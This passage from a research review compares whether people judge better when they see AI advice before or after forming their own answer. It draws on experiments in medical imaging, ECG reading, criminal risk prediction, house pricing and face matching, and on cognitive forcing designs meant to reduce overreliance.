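The correct answers were also open to dispute. They came from the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, and the researchers deliberately chose images on which those radiologists disagreed. Their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Participants saw one image per dog, without the dog's medical history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

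### Physicians who thought aloud

The best medical evidence that diagnosing first can help doctors tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025), which followed an earlier research plan by Yin, Ngiam and Teo. Physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed cases. Some received AI advice with the clinical information, some received it after making an initial diagnosis, and a control group received none.

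Physicians who diagnosed first (the human-first group) were the most accurate, and their confidence best matched their accuracy. The control group did worst on both measures. The human-first group was better than the AI-first group at telling right advice from wrong, and it gained more from good advice that contradicted the first diagnosis. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists, by contrast, hardly changed their diagnoses in response to such advice.

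The recordings suggest why. Physicians who diagnosed first went through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They could compare the advice with the assessment they had already made, much as participants in Rader and colleagues' study could compare advice about someone's age with their own guess.

Thinking aloud may be part of why this worked. Someone who has to voice each step cannot easily enter a hasty guess. The veterinary radiologists had 33 questions per image, all preset to "no", and could record a provisional judgement by leaving most of them unchanged. Their AI also gave scores and flags without any reasoning. Both groups of advised physicians thought aloud, so thinking aloud does not by itself explain the difference between them. Still, the benefit may not carry over to a busy clinic where doctors only have to fill in a box.

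An earlier think-aloud experiment, *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), also traced errors to how physicians handled advice. It gave 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians both right and wrong advice from an AI. Wrong diagnoses often came from lapses in how the physicians monitored their own reasoning while they assessed the AI's.

When doctors diagnose first and then revise their answer after seeing AI advice, they can appear to have reconsidered the case carefully when they have only deferred to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms, saw an AI's output and gave their reasons for any change. Some of those who changed a grade said that the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others said that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When residents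 changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

### When seeing the AI first worked better

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with simulated AI in which doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice first, the opposite of the think-aloud result.

In one experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The AI was right on 70% of them. The researchers randomly assigned 23 doctors to an AI-first workflow and 21 to a human-first one. They used the human-first group's provisional diagnoses to measure unaided accuracy.

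| ECG readers | Unaided | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| Experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

These gains are large enough to need a closer look. If novices are right on 45% of recordings, the AI is right on 70%, and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 1 − (0.55 × 0.30) = 83.5% of recordings. To score 83% by choosing between their own answer and the AI's, novices would have had to pick the right one in almost every disagreement, which would be remarkable for people who were wrong on most recordings by themselves.

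The 83% figure could have other explanations. Readers typed their diagnoses freely, so a suggestion might have led them to an answer that neither they nor the AI would have given alone. The AI-first group may also have been better at reading ECGs, since the researchers matched the groups for expertise but never measured how the AI-first group did unaided. The result favours showing the AI's advice first, but the 20-point gap among novices probably doesn't reliably predict what a hospital would see.

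In the other experiment, 12 radiologists each read 240 knee scans. For half of the scans, they saw the AI's suggestion before making a diagnosis, and for the other half they made their own diagnosis first. The AI was right on 80% of the scans. In each workflow, half of the suggestions came with a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI.

| Knee scans | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
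| Less specialised, no heat map | 84% | 81% |
| More specialised, no heat map | 85% | 85% |
| Less specialised, with heat map | 73% | 83% |
| More specialised, with heat map | 80% | 86% |

Cabitza and colleagues report that the AI-first workflow was significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.033). The table shows that this advantage came from the suggestions with heat maps. Without heat maps, the human-first workflow was as good or slightly better. With them, less specialised radiologists who had diagnosed first did worse than they had unaided (77%). The experiment is therefore better evidence that heat maps can do harm when shown after a diagnosis than that AI-first is better in general. The experiment had only 12 radiologists, and none of the comparisons between individual versions of the workflow reached significance.

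Cabitza and colleagues offer two explanations for the AI-first advantage. Doctors who have already committed to a diagnosis may stick to it when the AI disagrees. Or the AI's suggestion may replace the doctor's own gut reaction, leaving the doctor free to examine the suggestion more critically. The researchers also point out that ECG machines have long printed automatic readings, so cardiologists are used to judging a suggestion alongside the trace. Even so, they recommend a human-first workflow when a hospital introduces AI, and at intervals afterwards, so that the hospital can use doctors' provisional judgements to check whether the AI is improving or harming decisions.

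*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) makes their 2023 result look less general. It compared several ways of using AI for knee scans, ECGs, orthopaedic X-rays and endoscopy, and showing the AI's answer from the start worked best only for ECGs. The ECG results appear to come from the same 44 readers and 20 recordings as in the 2023 study, so they are not a second confirmation. For the other three tasks, the most accurate approach never showed doctors the AI's advice and asked a second doctor for an opinion when the first disagreed with the AI.

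An older experiment with breast ultrasound also favoured the AI-first workflow. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2018), Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues had three radiologists rate how likely 500 breast lesions were to be malignant. The radiologists rated each lesion without the AI, then saw its assessment and rated the lesion again. Four weeks later, they rated 450 of the lesions with the AI's assessment on screen from the start.

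The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. AUC is the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen malignant lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Radiologist | Unaided | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

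The AI alone scored 0.865. On average, the radiologists improved on their unaided scores by 0.067 when they saw the AI's assessment first, about twice the 0.033 they gained when they diagnosed first. Only the three AI-first gains were statistically significant. Barinov and colleagues suspected that radiologists who had already formed an opinion resisted assessments that contradicted it.

However, the design favored the AI-first workflow. All three radiologists used it second, after they had seen the same lesions and the AI's assessments of them, and had learned how the software behaved. Barinov also worked at Koios Medical, which made the software. The results combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so readers can't tell whether the radiologists followed the advice more selectively or just more often. Since the AI outperformed each of them, following it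 more often would have been enough to raise their scores.

Barinov and colleagues noted that earlier research on computer-aided detection had found little difference between the two orders. Detection software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist can combine its marks with their own in either order. But an AI diagnosis can contradict the one a doctor has already made, so the order may matter more for diagnosis.

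### When diagnosing first brought doctors closer to the AI

In most of these experiments, doctors who diagnosed first followed the AI less, but in a recent one with a language model, they followed it more. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, which combines a medical language model with searches of the research literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case, read PULSE's output and diagnosed it again. Another three junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

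Final accuracy was similar, at 48–56% in the human-first group and 45–62% in the AI-first group. PULSE alone scored 57%. But the human-first doctors ended up closer to PULSE. Only one of the two was right in 6–15% of their cases, compared with 12–37% in the AI-first group. The human-first doctors also corrected 35–47% of their initial errors after reading PULSE's output, whereas the veterinary radiologists had rarely revised anything.

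The groups were tiny and contained different people, so the difference may be due to the individuals. If it is real, one likely reason is that these doctors had little confidence in their own diagnoses. Junior specialists working alone were right on only about 35% of the cases, and Yaniv found that people who know less discount advice less. The human-first workflow also gave them a second round just to consider PULSE's answer, whereas someone who has the output from the start can skim it while making their own diagnosis.

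Senior doctors may react differently. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists, specialists in rehabilitation medicine, diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos under both workflows. Diagnosing first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could worsen performance on difficult ones. The proposed explanation is that experts feel their professional identity is threatened when the AI contradicts a diagnosis they have already recorded, especially if their standing depends on making such decisions alone. Seeing the AI's answer first provoked less resistance but risked overreliance on the AI in simpler cases.

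In the mammography and aneurysm experiments, experience protected doctors from wrong advice, but it may also make them slower to accept right advice once they have committed to a diagnosis. A human-first workflow would then add caution among experienced doctors, who are already the most cautious about AI advice.

### Where the medical studies agree

The accuracy results conflict less when viewed alongside the accuracy of the doctors and the AI. In this table, the figures for ECGs and knee scans are those without explanations, and the ultrasound figures are averages.

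| Experiment | Doctors alone | AI alone | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, dog X-rays | About 90% | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| Barinov and colleagues, ultrasound (AUC) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Cabitza and colleagues, ECGs | 45–66% | 70% | 63–68% | 82–83% |
| Cabitza and colleagues, knee scans | 77–81% | 80% | 84–85% | 81–85% |
| Huang and colleagues, junior specialists | About 35% | 57% | 48–56% | 45–60% |

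The AI-first workflow did better in the first three experiments, where the AI was more accurate than the doctors. It had no advantage for knee scans, where the AI and the doctors were about equally accurate. This pattern would make sense if seeing the advice first mainly makes doctors more willing to follow it, because following advice more often helps only when the adviser is better. The hormonal cases fit this explanation less well, since PULSE was far better than the junior specialists but the order still made little difference to accuracy. In those cases, however, the human-first doctors followed the AI more closely than the AI-first doctors did.

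None of these five experiments used an AI that was clearly worse than the doctors, although an AI-first workflow should do the most harm in that situation. An AI could be worse than the doctors in a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in its training data. An AI that is better than its users overall can also be worse on one kind of case, which its average accuracy would not show.

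In the experiments that analyzed wrong advice separately, some doctors followed it whether they diagnosed before or after seeing it. Diagnosing first at most made this less common, and the veterinary radiologists who followed less wrong advice this way also missed more of what the AI got right. The exception is *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, in which physicians who diagnosed first became better at handling both correct and wrong advice. They were also the ones who had demonstrably worked through the case before the advice arrived.

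In the two imaging experiments that measured agreement among doctors, doctors agreed more when they saw the AI's advice first. In the ultrasound experiment, two radiologists who rated the same lesions with the AI's assessment on screen agreed with each other more closely than one radiologist agreed with their own unaided ratings from four weeks earlier. This consistency is welcome when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, a second radiologist who has seen the same suggestion is less likely to catch the first one's mistake.

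## Does the order matter outside medicine, and why do studies disagree?

Outside medicine, most experiments that compare the two workflows find little difference in final accuracy. Some find that seeing the advice first makes people faster or more likely to accept wrong advice, and one pair of experiments found that seeing the advice first helps only when the AI is good. Most of these experiments were done online with members of the public, so their samples are often larger than those in medical studies but include few professionals.

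### Wrong advice about defendants

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. (Some of that agreement may be with ratings they would have given anyway.)

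In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three fictional defendants. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements that either all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A supposed AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third.

The AI-first group confirmed or changed the AI's rating, then gave their own verdict with the rating off the screen. The human-first group did these steps in reverse order. Verdicts and changed ratings could be high, medium or low. The table shows how many people were right about the third defendant.

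| | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict, with the rating off the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Answer with the rating on the screen | 43% | 34% |

Agudo and colleagues emphasise the top row, which compares people who had not yet seen the wrong rating with people who had. This comparison shows that wrong advice does harm, not whether the order matters. Once both groups had seen the rating, the gap was nine points and not significant (p = 0.26).

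Only 10 people in the human-first group and 15 in the AI-first group adopted the wrong rating outright. The other 67 people who got the third defendant wrong with the rating on screen chose "medium". The advice mostly left people undecided, and a measure of overreliance that counts only people who end up with the AI's answer would miss this.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, nine defendants and clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong about three defendants. People now gave their own verdicts on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements indicated innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had already seen the AI's rating put guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not. When the statements indicated guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 71 and 80. Once the human-first group saw the rating too, however, some people abandoned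 the good verdicts they had just recorded, and the two groups' results were almost the same. In the human-first group 31% were right about all three defendants the AI was wrong about, compared with 30% in the AI-first group.

### Predicting rearrests and unpaid loans

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) provides the clearest result in favour of judging first. Green and Chen asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court, and 732 people to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each person saw 40 real cases under one of six conditions, including one with no algorithm, one that showed the algorithm's estimate from the start, and one in which people made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

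Green and Chen scored every estimate with a formula that rewards honest probabilities:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives a 30% chance of default to a borrower who repays the loan scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

The human-first condition had the best average score for both defendants and loans. The gain was probably small because there was little room for improvement. People judging defendants averaged 0.768 across all conditions, while the algorithm alone scored 0.803.

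In every condition, including when they judged first, people failed to match their reliance to the algorithm's performance and could not accurately assess its predictions or their own. The advantage of judging first may have come from simply averaging their own estimate with the algorithm's, which can reduce error even if the person cannot tell which estimate is better.

Two years later, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) found that order made almost no difference in a very similar task. Fogliato, who also led the experiment with X-rays of dogs, and his colleagues asked 531 online workers to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. Everyone practised on 14 offenders without the tool and learned what had happened to each. They then judged 25 more using a statistical tool that was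 right about 66% of the time, and received no further feedback. About half worked AI-first.

Performance was nearly identical in the two groups. The human-first group's final risk estimates were significantly closer to the tool's, the opposite of what anchoring on the advice would predict. The junior specialists who used PULSE had shown the same pattern, perhaps because they too had a second round just to consider the advice. However, the statistical test treated each person's 25 predictions as if they came from 25 unrelated people. This overstates the certainty of the results, so the evidence for the reversal may be weaker than it appears.

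Each participant gave both a percentage chance of rearrest and a yes-or-no prediction, and the percentages showed much more reliance on the tool. People moved their percentages substantially towards the tool's but rarely changed a yes to a no or the reverse. They often predicted a rearrest even when they thought it well under 50% likely, so someone who lowered an estimate from 60% to 45% after seeing the tool's might still answer yes. Overall, they predicted that 59% of the offenders would be rearrested, while the tool predicted 30% and the true figure was 42%.

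### Photographs, deepfakes and house prices

Tejeda and colleagues inferred hidden reliance from blocks of images with and without AI, and also compared final accuracy under the two orders. They assigned each person one of three image classifiers.

| Classifier | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 57% | 56% |
| About as accurate as people | 62% | 61% |
| More accurate than people | 68% | 65% |

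None of these differences was convincing. If seeing the advice first simply made people more willing to follow it, the AI-first group should have done worse with the weakest classifier, but it did not. These participants had unusually good information about when to follow the AI, because they could see how confident it was, knew how well they could make out a blurred bear or chair, and learned the right answer after every image.

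The order also made no difference in a large online experiment reported in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), in which people tried to spot deepfakes (fake media made with AI). Advice improved their performance whether it came with the material or after a first answer. A computer model of their choices suggested that their willingness to agree with the AI depended on trust, which changed during the task with how capable they expected the AI to be.

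*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (Introzzi, 2025) tested both orders on the same people. About 40 participants in the United Kingdom estimated the asking prices of 60 London homes from photographs and descriptions. They priced 20 homes alone, 20 by making their own estimate before seeing the AI's advice, and 20 by seeing the advice first. The advice came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer versions. Participants received no feedback.

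| | Average error | Average distance from Gemini's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | £125,411 | £128,771 |
| AI-first | £84,802 | £39,241 |
| Human-first | £79,004 | £44,342 |
| Gemini alone | £66,250 | |

Introzzi predicted that people would be more accurate when they saw the advice first. They were slightly more accurate when they made their own estimate first, but the difference was not significant. Neither was the difference in how close people came to Gemini's estimates. The reported statistics imply that the true difference in error probably lies between about £14,000 in favour of human-first and £2,000 in favour of AI-first. By comparison, the advice itself reduced the average error by about £43,000.

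People may respond to the order in opposite ways that cancel out in an average. Introzzi sorted the participants into five groups and found one that did much better human-first (an average error of about £69,000 against £106,000) and another that did better AI-first (£124,000 against £142,000). But with only 20 homes per person in each workflow, some people would seem to do better with one order by chance, and a method that looks for groups would put them together. A designer would need to see the same people do better with the same order in a second experiment before matching workflows to individuals.

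### Time pressure and teams

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for sick aliens by working through a list of logical rules. A supposed AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, with a short reason for each recommendation. The best medicine earned one point and the inferior one half a point, so the AI's recommendations averaged 0.70 points.

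In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without on-screen countdown timers. Without timers, the AI-first and human-first groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or overreliance. With timers, the AI-first group was faster (p = 0.02) and accepted more of the AI's inferior or wrong recommendations (p = 0.04), though accuracy was still similar. If this result holds up, an AI-first workflow carries more risk in a busy emergency department than a laboratory test without time pressure would suggest.

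Some people relied on the AI too much whatever the conditions. Those who overrelied more than others in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well. An exploratory analysis suggested that making these people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice could improve their accuracy by slowing them down.

All these participants worked alone. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments with teams that made predictions together. Teams that received an algorithm's advice earlier adopted it more readily and made better decisions. They also put less effort into working out together what the problem was and which factors led to which outcomes. The second experiment varied the algorithm's quality. When the algorithm was poor, early advice hurt performance because the teams relied on the advice more and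 had done less thinking of their own.

### The results side by side

| Experiment | People | AI alone | Final accuracy | Other effects of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues, defendants | 150 and 260 | Right on 66% | No clear difference | No clear difference in accepting wrong ratings |
| Green and Chen, defendants and loans | 1,156 and 732, in six conditions | Slightly better than people on defendants | Human-first best | Poor judgement of the algorithm in both orders |
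| Fogliato and colleagues, rearrest | 531 | Right on 66% | Nearly identical | Human-first closer to the tool |
| Tejeda and colleagues, photographs | 135 | Worse than, equal to or better than people | No clear difference | Similar patterns of reliance |
| *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, deepfakes | Large online sample | Good enough to help | No difference | |
| Introzzi, house prices | About 40 | Much better than people | No clear difference | No clear difference in closeness to the AI |
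| Swaroop and colleagues, puzzles | 316 | Scored 0.70 | Similar | AI-first faster, with more overreliance, under time pressure |
| *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams | Two experiments | Varied | Early advice better, but worse if the AI was poor | Less joint reasoning with early advice |

### Explanations with evidence behind them

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers chose to measure, because the same experiment can appear to show a large effect of order on overreliance and none on accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues found in their smaller experiment that people who were not under time pressure gave the same answer as the AI on 51% of its inferior or wrong recommendations when they worked AI-first and 37% when they worked human-first, though they did not report this difference as significant. The two groups' accuracy scores were 0.74 and 0.75.

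Both can be true because the AI made such recommendations on only 40% of the puzzles. A 14-point rise in overreliance affects about 5.6 puzzles in every hundred, and on about half of those, choosing the inferior medicine still earned half a point. The rise therefore loses about four points per hundred puzzles, even if everyone would otherwise have found the best medicine. People who see the advice first can recover most of that loss on the puzzles where the AI is right.

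The same reasoning shows why it matters how often the AI errs in the test cases. With the dog X-rays, seeing the advice first raised accuracy by about two points when the AI was right and lowered it by about four when it was wrong. If a is the share of cases on which the AI is right, the net effect of showing the advice first is:

2a − 4(1 − a) = 6a − 4

The predicted difference between the two orders is zero when the AI is right on two-thirds of cases. Showing the AI's advice first has a small advantage above that rate and a small disadvantage below it. In the experiments on defendants and rearrest, the AI was right on 66% of cases, so these figures predict almost no difference there. The match between prediction and result may be a coincidence, since the two effects behind the prediction are imprecise estimates from one small group of veterinary radiologists.

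There is some evidence that the AI's quality decides which order is better. The most direct support comes from the INSEAD teams, who varied the algorithm's quality themselves and found that early advice became harmful when the algorithm was poor. But quality can't be the whole explanation, because Tejeda and colleagues also varied it and found no such reversal. In Introzzi's study, Gemini was much better than the participants at pricing homes, so following it more closely should have helped them, but they moved most of the way towards its estimates in either order.

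Several experiments were too small to rule out effects that would matter to a hospital or court. Tejeda and colleagues had 20 AI-first and 25 human-first participants for each classifier. With groups of that size, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. In the first experiment on defendants, the nine-point gap with the rating on screen is compatible with anything from a 25-point advantage for judging first to a 7-point disadvantage. Even the second, with 260 people, is compatible with a difference of around ten points in either direction.

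The most likely reason Green and Chen disagree with Fogliato and colleagues is that judging first has a small benefit in crime prediction tasks like theirs, which shows up in some experiments and not in others. Both studies paid American online workers for accurate predictions, and their algorithms were of similar quality. Small samples do not explain the disagreement, since Fogliato and colleagues had more people in each order. They did set a much stricter threshold for significance, 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05, so an effect had to be roughly one and a half times as large to have the same chance of passing. But they also described performance as nearly identical, so they did not simply overlook a large gap.

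### Explanations that nobody has properly tested

Feedback might make the order less important by teaching people when to trust the AI. That would fit Tejeda and colleagues' results, but the deepfake and house-price experiments found no effect of order either, and Introzzi gave no feedback. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who learned the outcome of every case did no better than people with no algorithm. Feedback may help more with images, where the right answer shows whether the AI was wrong. By contrast, if a defendant with an estimated 30% risk is rearrested, the estimate may still have been sound. Researchers would have to compare both orders with and without feedback to settle this.

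Expertise may also explain the disagreement, since several medical experiments found that order had an effect and most experiments with the public did not. But the two groups of experiments also differ in their tasks, AI systems and measures of accuracy. Agudo and colleagues justified using members of the public by citing earlier research in which laypeople behaved much like professionals when using such systems. Researchers have still not given the same cases in both orders to both the public and professionals such as doctors or judges.

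These experiments also did not vary how firmly people had to commit to their first answer. Participants could revise it freely, and no colleague would see it. If commitment works as it did in Deutsch and Gerard's line-judgment experiment, a judge or loan officer whose first answer goes on file may resist the advice more than these participants did.

It may also matter whether early advice lets people skip any work. People can recognise a photograph of a chair instantly, and those predicting rearrests typically spent about ten seconds on each offender, so seeing the advice first could not save them much thought. The INSEAD teams had more reasoning to skip and skipped some of it, and the physicians who thought aloud were in a similar position. The alien puzzles fit this idea only in part. They took people about a minute each to solve alone, so there was plenty of work to avoid, but in the larger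 experiment the AI-first group saved time and overrelied more only under time pressure.

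## Does making people wait for advice or ask for it reduce overreliance?

Early advice may do harm by letting people skip judging for themselves, so designers have tried to make that harder to do. This approach, called cognitive forcing, has reduced overreliance in some experiments. But it has not reliably made people more accurate than simply showing them the advice, often because they also use correct advice less.

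### From checklists to delayed advice

The idea comes from medicine. Doctors who misdiagnose a patient often have the knowledge they need but put the information together badly. Buçinca and colleagues describe two remedies: teaching doctors about common biases in advance, and interrupting them as they decide. The interruption might be a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" in which the doctor stops to reconsider, or a requirement to rule out another diagnosis. Studies of doctors suggest that interruptions improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

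Designers can interrupt a person who receives AI advice in four main ways. The radiologist's software, for example, could hold back its pneumonia flag for 30 seconds after the film opens. It could show the flag only on request. It could ask for the radiologist's first answer before showing the flag, which is the human-first workflow. Or it could ask for that first answer and show the flag only if its own answer differs.

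A delay is meant to give people time to form their own guess, which they can then check the AI's answer against. Buçinca and colleagues took this idea from a 2019 experiment by Park and colleagues, in which people became more accurate when an algorithm answered slowly. But a delay doesn't force anyone to think, and a radiologist could spend a 30-second wait reading email.

Giving advice only when people ask for it addresses a different problem, which psychologists call reactance. People sometimes resist unrequested advice, especially if it contradicts what they already think. Showing people advice only when the AI disagrees with them spares them from reading confirmations, but then all the advice they see is unrequested and contradicts them.

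### Swapping ingredients

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs with 199 online workers in the United States. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. People had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. Random guessing would identify the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get the whole answer right 1% of the time.

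The researchers simulated an AI that was right on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. It always gave an explanation that listed four substitutes and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

Two plain versions showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also warned people when the AI was unsure. The three forcing versions made people click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it. Another version had no AI. Each person answered 12 scored questions with each of two versions, and the AI was wrong on three of every 12.

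| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But even with forcing, only 27% of people given wrong advice found it, compared with 49% of people who had no AI.

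Across all the questions, people did no better with forcing than with plain explanations. Judging from the averages, forcing made them slightly worse when the AI was right. With plain explanations, people removed the right ingredient on 56% of all questions but on only 8% of the quarter where the AI was wrong, so their score on the rest must have been about (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75, or 72%. The same calculation for forcing gives 67%. In 100 questions, forcing would gain about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lose about four where it was right, though the loss is uncertain because the gap between 72% and 67% is within the margin of error.

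The experiment cannot show which of the three forcing designs worked best, or whether all of them worked. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs and reported their results together. Only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a 30-second delay in particular reduces overreliance.

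*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still centres on the machine's recommendation, because the explanation covers only what the AI chose. In the meal task, for example, if the AI missed the rice, its explanation compared four substitutes for some other ingredient. Studying them carefully would not have revealed the mistake, so people had to look at the photograph again to find it.

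### Who liked it and who gained

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that designers face a trade-off between making a system effective and making it acceptable. People handled wrong advice better when they trusted the system less, liked it less and found the task harder.

The average ratings show this trade-off only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust at 3.91 with plain explanations and 3.72 with forcing, a difference that was not significant. They rated the system significantly more complex with forcing (2.95 against 2.64) but the task no more difficult (2.84 against 2.86). The difficulty ratings offer little support for the suggestion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that forcing may have worked by making the task harder.

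Most of the evidence for a trade-off comes from correlations between people's ratings and their performance, which have other possible explanations. Someone who trusts the AI more will probably follow more of its mistakes, whatever the design. People who liked the system more were also worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right, perhaps because people who struggled with the task were more grateful for help.

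Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a high half and a low half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of entirely correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half. Only the increase in the high half was statistically significant. They warn that forcing could widen the gap between people who already think carefully and those who don't.

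The gap was smaller for the first step. The half who enjoy thinking more improved from 8% to 29%, and the half who enjoy it less improved from 9% to 26%. Both gains were significant. The half who enjoy thinking more liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the plain ones, while the other half rated the two about the same.

### Asking for advice about faces

The most informative later test is *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). In three preregistered experiments, people living in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man. Advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the model could be wrong but not how often.

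In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs, half with the AI's answer on screen and half with its answer available at the press of a key. When they had to ask for the answer, they did so on only 27% of pairs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs. When the AI was right, people did slightly better if they saw its answer automatically (p = 0.049). When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, but the difference was not significant.

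When people asked for the AI's advice, they followed it more than when it appeared automatically, mainly when it was right. When they didn't ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its help. People probably asked when they were unsure, and someone who is unsure has little basis for rejecting an answer. Having to ask therefore meant that people saw advice less often, but it didn't make them more critical of the advice they saw.

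In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict, but sometimes had to ask if they wanted to see a similarity score, a percentage for how alike the AI rated the two faces. They asked for the score on 12% of the pairs where the verdict was right and 20% where it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. But they made more mistakes when they asked than when they didn't, mainly by rejecting correct verdicts. Kokje and colleagues think that people asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict, and that a percentage alone did little to change their minds.

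Kokje and colleagues conclude that showing scores on request reduced overreliance compared with showing them automatically. The evidence is weak, because the improvement when the AI's verdict was wrong was not significant. Each participant saw only about six wrong verdicts under each design, because a realistic test of an accurate AI includes few errors.

The effect of asking may also depend on what people ask for. Kokje and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 experiment by Papenkordt, in which people who asked for explanations followed the AI more. Those explanations gave reasons in words, and asking for them reduced underreliance but not overreliance.

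### Advice only when the two disagree

In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without advice and 40 with the AI's answer on screen from the start. For another 40, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Both kinds of advice made people more accurate than no advice. Showing advice only after disagreement produced the highest average accuracy, 93.2%, slightly above the AI's own 92.5%, but its lead over showing advice from the start was not significant.

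The errors behind these averages run against the usual expectation that a human-first design reduces overreliance and increases underreliance.

| Errors as a share of all pairs | Advice from the start | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong, person switched to its answer | | 0.9% |
| AI wrong, person had already made the same mistake | | 1.9% |
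| AI wrong, person wrong (total) | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Kokje and colleagues show that people ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often when advice appeared only if they disagreed with the AI. This happened on 38% of the pairs the AI got wrong, compared with 28% when people saw its answer from the start, and performance on these pairs was significantly worse. The paper describes overreliance as lower with advice only on disagreement, at 0.9% against 2.1%, but the 2.1% includes people who would have made the AI's mistake without any help. The 0.9% leaves such people out because they never saw any advice.

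This points to a weakness in showing advice only when the AI disagrees with the person. If a radiologist and the software both miss the same pneumonia, nothing appears on the screen, and the radiologist can reasonably take that as confirmation.

When people did see the AI contradict them, they switched to its answer in 59% of the cases where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. They told good advice from bad much better than the people Schemmer and colleagues tested with hotel reviews. Faces may be easier because a person can look at the two photographs again and see what they missed, whereas rereading a review seldom reveals whether someone made it up.

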